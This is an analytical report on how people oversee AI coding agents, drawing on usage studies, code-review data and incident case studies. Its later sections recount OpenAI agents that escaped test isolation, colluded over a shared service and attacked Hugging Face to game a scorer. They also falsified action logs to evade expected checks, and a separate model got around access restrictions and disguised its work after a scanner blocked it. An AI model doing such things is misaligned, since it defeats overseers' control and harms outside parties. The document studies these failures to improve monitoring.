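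On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic treats these pauses as a form of oversight that the agent initiates, but acknowledges that they may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. They also can't help people catch a mistake when the agent shows no doubt about it.

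*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they waited until the agent had stopped, then corrected its output, rejected it or reported a failure. Only about one in 11 of all these objections was an interruption, so interruption rates leave out most of the corrections people make.

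Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account. The two studies may define a question differently, and their users differ. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the public collection is biased towards successful sessions because developers had to install a logging tool and save their work for a session to be included. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if users had abandoned another 20% of sessions and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

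These logs also show why acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Users committed, or saved to their projects, 59.4% of all the code the agents wrote. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, that share was 65.0%, but a scanning program found that these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as sessions in which people wrote all the code. The logs don't show whether users accepted more because the agent understood them better or because they checked less.

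### Fewer interventions and more success

Anthropic reports that its staff's interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less did not necessarily cause the improvement.

A better agent would produce the same pattern. Anthropic released two stronger models in those months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If an older model makes five mistakes per session that its user has to correct, and a newer one makes three, interventions fall and success rises, even though each intervention helps as much as before. If users of the newer model stopped intervening, its three mistakes would go uncorrected and success would fall.

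Staff may also have learned to write clearer instructions. The success ratings may be inaccurate too, because Claude judged from each session whether the task had succeeded, and a session with few complaints may look more successful than it was. To measure the effect of the interventions, Anthropic would have had to give staff the same model and similar tasks while varying how often they could step in.

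Users' expertise can distort comparisons between long, independent runs and short ones in the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. In sessions that a model rated as expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five in novice sessions. Verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher, compared with 15% of novice sessions. Better results in longer runs might therefore come from the user's knowledge rather than the agent's independence.

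The model rated users' expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which removes some differences between users' tasks but does not fix this problem with the ratings.

### Approvals, harm and output in production

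According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, users approved 97% of permission requests. They may have reviewed the requests carelessly, or few of the commands may have been dangerous, so the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of carelessness. The 39% rejection rate for plans is no easier to interpret.

Selection affects both rates. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so the 97% leaves out many users who were least interested in reviewing requests. Plans probably come up more often in large or loosely defined projects, and they concern choices people like to make themselves. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of decisions about what to do and only 20% of decisions about how to do it.

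The post also reports that, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database is an example of a 7.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each mode contain serious harm. If the system flags 380 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The system might flag more automatic sessions because they run longer and contain more actions. Users could also produce the gap by choosing manual approval for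 their riskiest projects.

A manual session may also contain commands that no person reviewed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The automated mode doesn't apply the broadest rules. Part of the gap may therefore come from these rules rather than from how well people review the requests they see. The automated check could still be safer, but these figures can't establish that it is.

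Anthropic also reports that business users of the automated mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for merging into a shared project. More productive developers may have adopted the mode first. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found this pattern at a software company, where early adopters of AI tools had been submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests before they adopted the tools. Even if the automated mode caused the 25% increase, a count of pull requests measures the quantity of work, so it wouldn't show that the work was better.

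### Reviewers who face twice as much code

He and colleagues also studied how code review changed as output grew. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

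He and colleagues estimated how much of the doubling in output came from AI by comparing each developer's change in output after adopting the tools with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by about 46% and that the rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the gain.

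The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Before | After |
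|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without a human comment quadrupled. For the typical reviewer, approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This suggests that people had little attention left to give, although an approval without comment may follow a careful reading.

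Measured quality didn't fall noticeably. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage because neither measure covers service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain.

The revert share can also fall without any improvement. If four of 100 pull requests need reverting and a company adds 100 harmless ones, the share drops from 4% to 2%, but the original work is just as faulty. Less reassuringly, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. Authors weren't more likely to submit a bug fix than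 a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but this test is coarse because it doesn't check whether the fix concerned the same code.

At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite in open-source projects, where agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. Agents there may have received smaller and better-defined tasks. Some projects may also have skipped review, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit one.

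Differences between contributors can also be mistaken for differences between AI and human code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that the typical human review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for other pull requests. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. A few prolific people whose work is seldom reviewed could produce such a gap even if reviewers treat AI code the same as other code.

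### What developers check and skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could touch, working out a plan with it and splitting the task into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because the pieces were small enough to check afterwards.

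When they did check, they often used shortcuts. Some read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the changes or treated passing tests as proof the code was right, although every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the supplied tests. They were also more inclined to trust an agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

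After asking an agent to fix one fault, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer said that redirecting an agent partway through didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over. This fits the controlled experiments in which models handled late corrections badly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 63% compared an AI agent's code with the requirements and 56% inspected the exact changes, but only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions. Logs matter because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the finished code.

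Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

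Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. In Anthropic's records, too, missing context and corrections were the main cause of interruptions. People seem to interrupt agents mainly to get the work they wanted, and much less to prevent harm.

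In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, whereas Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers hardly ever watched. Longer tasks in 2026 may have made watching more worthwhile, or respondents may have described what they thought they should do. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, and Wu and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise suspect.

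### What supervision costs

Of the surveyed developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and understanding code they hadn't written ranked highest. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit this. The survey can't show whether tiring supervision leads people to accept such code or whether accepting it makes supervision more tiring.

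In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Developers who used AI for review did not generally report less difficulty with the volume of work, possibly because those with the most to review are the ones who turn to AI.

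Experienced users seem to want fewer but better-timed checks. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Milestone checks would reduce interruptions, but they would catch those bugs only if the developer had enough time and understanding to find them.

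### A trial that would measure quality

None of these sources compares the quality of similar work under different kinds of approval. A trial could make this comparison by randomly assigning real projects to one of three arrangements: approval of every action, an automated check, or approval of the plan with human review at milestones. Assigning whole projects would be better than assigning single sessions because developers share code, and a fault from one session can cause problems in the next.

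Reviewers who didn't know which arrangement each project used would then check a random sample of the finished work for defects. The researchers would count failures that appeared over the next several months. They would also need to record how much time people spent supervising and how often each arrangement blocked sound actions. Some users would get around manual approval by writing broad rules. The main analysis should keep their projects in the assigned group, because how often people avoid an arrangement is part of its effect.

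The sample size needed to compare two arrangements depends on the outcome. If 20% of pull requests contain a defect under one arrangement and 15% under the other, about 900 pull requests from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If serious harm occurs in one session per 1,000 under one arrangement and one per 2,000 under the other, the same chance of detection would require about 47,000 sessions from each. Both numbers would be larger in practice because work within a project tends to be similar.

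A company with thousands of pull requests a month, like the one He and colleagues studied, could therefore run the trial of defects by itself. The trial of serious harm would probably need an agent's developer to run it. Anthropic could have run one when it changed Claude Code's default in August 2026, but it started with certain subscription plans and left large businesses for later. If it had randomly chosen which accounts got the new default first, it could have compared harm across all their sessions without guessing why some users preferred to approve commands by hand.

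## Accidents and incidents in which monitoring was in place

Much of the evidence about serious harm comes from investigations of single cases. Two transport accidents and three incidents involving OpenAI's models show that monitoring can fail in very different ways.

### A safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system made a mistake. The manufacturer's emergency braking was disabled while Uber's computer was driving, so Herzberg's safety depended on the test software and the operator.

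The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one. The road was dry and had street lighting, so an operator watching it would probably have had time to brake. The operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards her phone for an extended period. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

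The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also blames Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Managers could review operators' behavior on earlier drives but rarely did. Fortune reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

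A second operator might have noticed the phone, although two operators can also become less attentive because each relies on the other. Reviewing recordings would have been cheaper than adding an operator. The lapses that lead to fatal crashes may be common even though the crashes are rare. If an operator uses her phone on one drive in five, a manager who watches recordings of ten random drives has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once.

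### A skipped checklist on Flight 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed shortly after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable panels that give a wing enough lift at low speed.

Two safeguards should have caught the wrong flap and slat setting. The pilots' taxi checklist covered it, and the aircraft had an automatic warning. The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) found that the crew did not carry out the checklist. The warning system had no electrical power, so it did not sound. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, the NTSB named the omitted checklist as the probable cause and the lack of power as a contributing factor, but could not determine why the power was missing.

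Silence from a warning system can mean either that the settings are right or that the system has failed. The NTSB therefore recommended changing aircraft of this type so that an existing light would indicate when the warning system had failed.

The role of interruption is disputed. While the crew was taxiing, a controller changed their runway, and they had to check whether the new one was long enough for the aircraft's weight. This came at about the time they should have set the flaps. According to Altmann and Trafton's account of memory, a new task at that moment could easily make a pilot lose track of the old one.

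The NTSB put more weight on discipline, finding that the crew had not followed the prescribed checklist procedures. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156* reports that the board blamed poor cockpit discipline, including skipped parts of the preflight checklists. An interruption during taxiing can't explain lapses that came before it, but the two explanations are compatible. The interruption may have made the pilots forget the flaps, while poor discipline meant that they didn't use the checklists to catch the mistake. Both pilots died, so investigators couldn't ask them why the flaps were missed.

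The pilots also had to remember to start the checklist, so one distraction could make them miss both an action and the check on it. Better discipline would only partly fix this. A safeguard that starts automatically doesn't have this problem if it has power.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, with some of its usual safeguards turned off, in environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents communicated through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

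OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its account begins two months before the attack, with agents in training.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people and monitoring systems did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
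| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert led staff to discover the takeover, rebuild the service and resume testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and identify its agents as the likely attackers |

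Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The 27 June alert is the most instructive because the responders understood much of what was happening. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but they still advised that the test could continue. One possible reason is that hacking looks less alarming in a test where some hacking is the assigned task.

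That information did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. When staff investigated the second alert on 5 and 6 July, those leaders did not know that the message board existed or see why the communication mattered. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The repair had closed one route to the internet but had not changed the agents' reasons to look for another.

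OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its own responsibility from this reply.

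### What the agents expected a monitor to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

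Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents therefore looked for a way to get the automated scorer to pass their work anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. They cheated anyway, and because they expected to be checked, they worked on falsifying the record. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them apparently small tests of the technique.

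The simplest model of inspection ignores the possibility that a worker can tamper with the evidence to lower the chance of getting caught, instead of behaving better. An agent with an impossible task has an especially strong reason to tamper, because honest work earns it nothing.

The agents made little effort to hide their plans from people, and discussed deceiving the scorer in their reasoning traces. But OpenAI had mainly monitored reasoning when its staff used models for coding, not in research tests like these. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

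That is plausible, given how explicit the traces were, but OpenAI built the system after learning what to look for. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. An alert alone is also not enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Future models may write less revealing reasoning, as OpenAI has already reported for Astra.

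No outsider has checked this claim or the account of what staff knew. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave the safeguards and the company's response out of the independent investigation. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They did not notice the model lying but couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading. Their conclusions about what the agents did are better supported than any conclusion about why nobody stopped them sooner.

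Most of the activity ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents.

### An Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

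The delay had two parts. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know about the access and could not respond to it. Then at least ten days passed between the discovery and the notice. During that time OpenAI could investigate, but a government that hadn't noticed the access on its own had no reason to check its records or change its credentials. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, but the second depends on how quickly a company decides to tell the people affected.

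The access also happened about three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had found it within a few days, its staff might have taken the 27 June alert more seriously. This is speculation, because the dates alone don't show why the discovery took so long, and the technical report on Hugging Face doesn't mention the Medicare case.

### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI did stop another model after noticing misbehaviour. The model was built to work alone for long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

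In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access, then published the results on a public website, as the task's instructions directed. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but too late to prevent other people from seeing the method and using it in their own work.

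In another case, the model disguised part of its work after an automated scanner had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that judged actions one at a time was likely to miss the purpose of the sequence. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers had the same difficulty when a harmless-looking request completed a forbidden chain of steps.

OpenAI suspended access, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and built new tests from the observed failures. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work so the user can decide whether to continue. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

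This is the most encouraging of the cases, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI reports neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, although it says it has kept adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The repeated tasks came from failures the company already knew about, which is an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

OpenAI rated all the actions the safeguards missed as low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so rating it as low severity seems to credit the safeguards with an outcome that was due to luck.

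OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The closer monitoring covered the model that staff were using but not the agents in the hacking tests, which shows that a company can correct a weakness in one department and still have it in another.

### Four kinds of failure

Most of these failures fall into four kinds, and several of the cases include more than one.

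| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| No one looked | The Tempe operator watched her phone, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed how operators behaved. The pilots of Flight 255 skipped the checklist. No monitor read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. |
| No one recognised the signal | Uber's software tracked Herzberg without identifying her as a pedestrian. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages and thought the test could continue. |
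| The response came late | OpenAI took more than five hours to start stopping its tests on 19 July. It notified Australia at least ten days after discovering the Medicare access. |
| The overseer could not act in time | Uber's software determined that a crash was imminent only when it could no longer prevent it. OpenAI withdrew its model's public post after others had copied the method. |

The warning system on Flight 255 doesn't fit well, because it had failed without anyone noticing. The alert of 27 June is also borderline, because the staff recognised what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. A clearer alert might therefore not have changed their decision.

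Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. More cameras would not have helped Uber, because its managers seldom used the recordings they already had. A rule about what to do when staff are unsure might have changed the advice of 27 June, but faster alerts would not have. OpenAI has now adopted such a rule, as part of changes that make its monitors more like approvers. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

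Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly harm follows. An overseer can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

On 19 July, the agents began reading the stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so pausing them within an hour of the alert would have prevented that. Against Hugging Face, they took about 11 and a half hours to get from first extracting internal data to running their own commands. In Tempe, the whole sequence lasted 5.6 seconds, which was too short for any procedure that begins by notifying someone outside the car. Noticing a problem also takes time, and in the Medicare case it took at least six weeks.

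### How often the same monitoring worked

Like other accident reports, these don't count the cases that ended safely, so they can't show how often the same arrangements succeeded. Pilots who use a checklist and find that the flaps are unset extend them and take off, and Uber's operators may have taken over correctly many times before the crash.

This gap also makes it hard to judge the people involved. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff handle 500 alerts from hacking tests in a year, and two of the alerts precede a real attack. Staff who let every test continue are right 498 times, but an investigator who examines only the other two cases will find the staff careless. Whether they should have stopped all 500 tests depends on how disruptive a pause is and how much harm an attack does. OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of alerts or how disruptive a pause would be.

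The cases that become public are also unlikely to be representative. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI chose to publish its account of the paused model. A company has more reason to describe a problem it caught than one that nobody else noticed, so voluntary accounts probably make monitoring look better than it is. Accident investigations have the opposite bias, because they begin only after monitoring has failed.

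According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigations of AI incidents establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. Investigators could also ask for every comparable alert from the previous few months, including those that staff dismissed. For the July attack, that would show whether the advice of 27 June was an unusual mistake or the normal response to an agent breaking out of its test.
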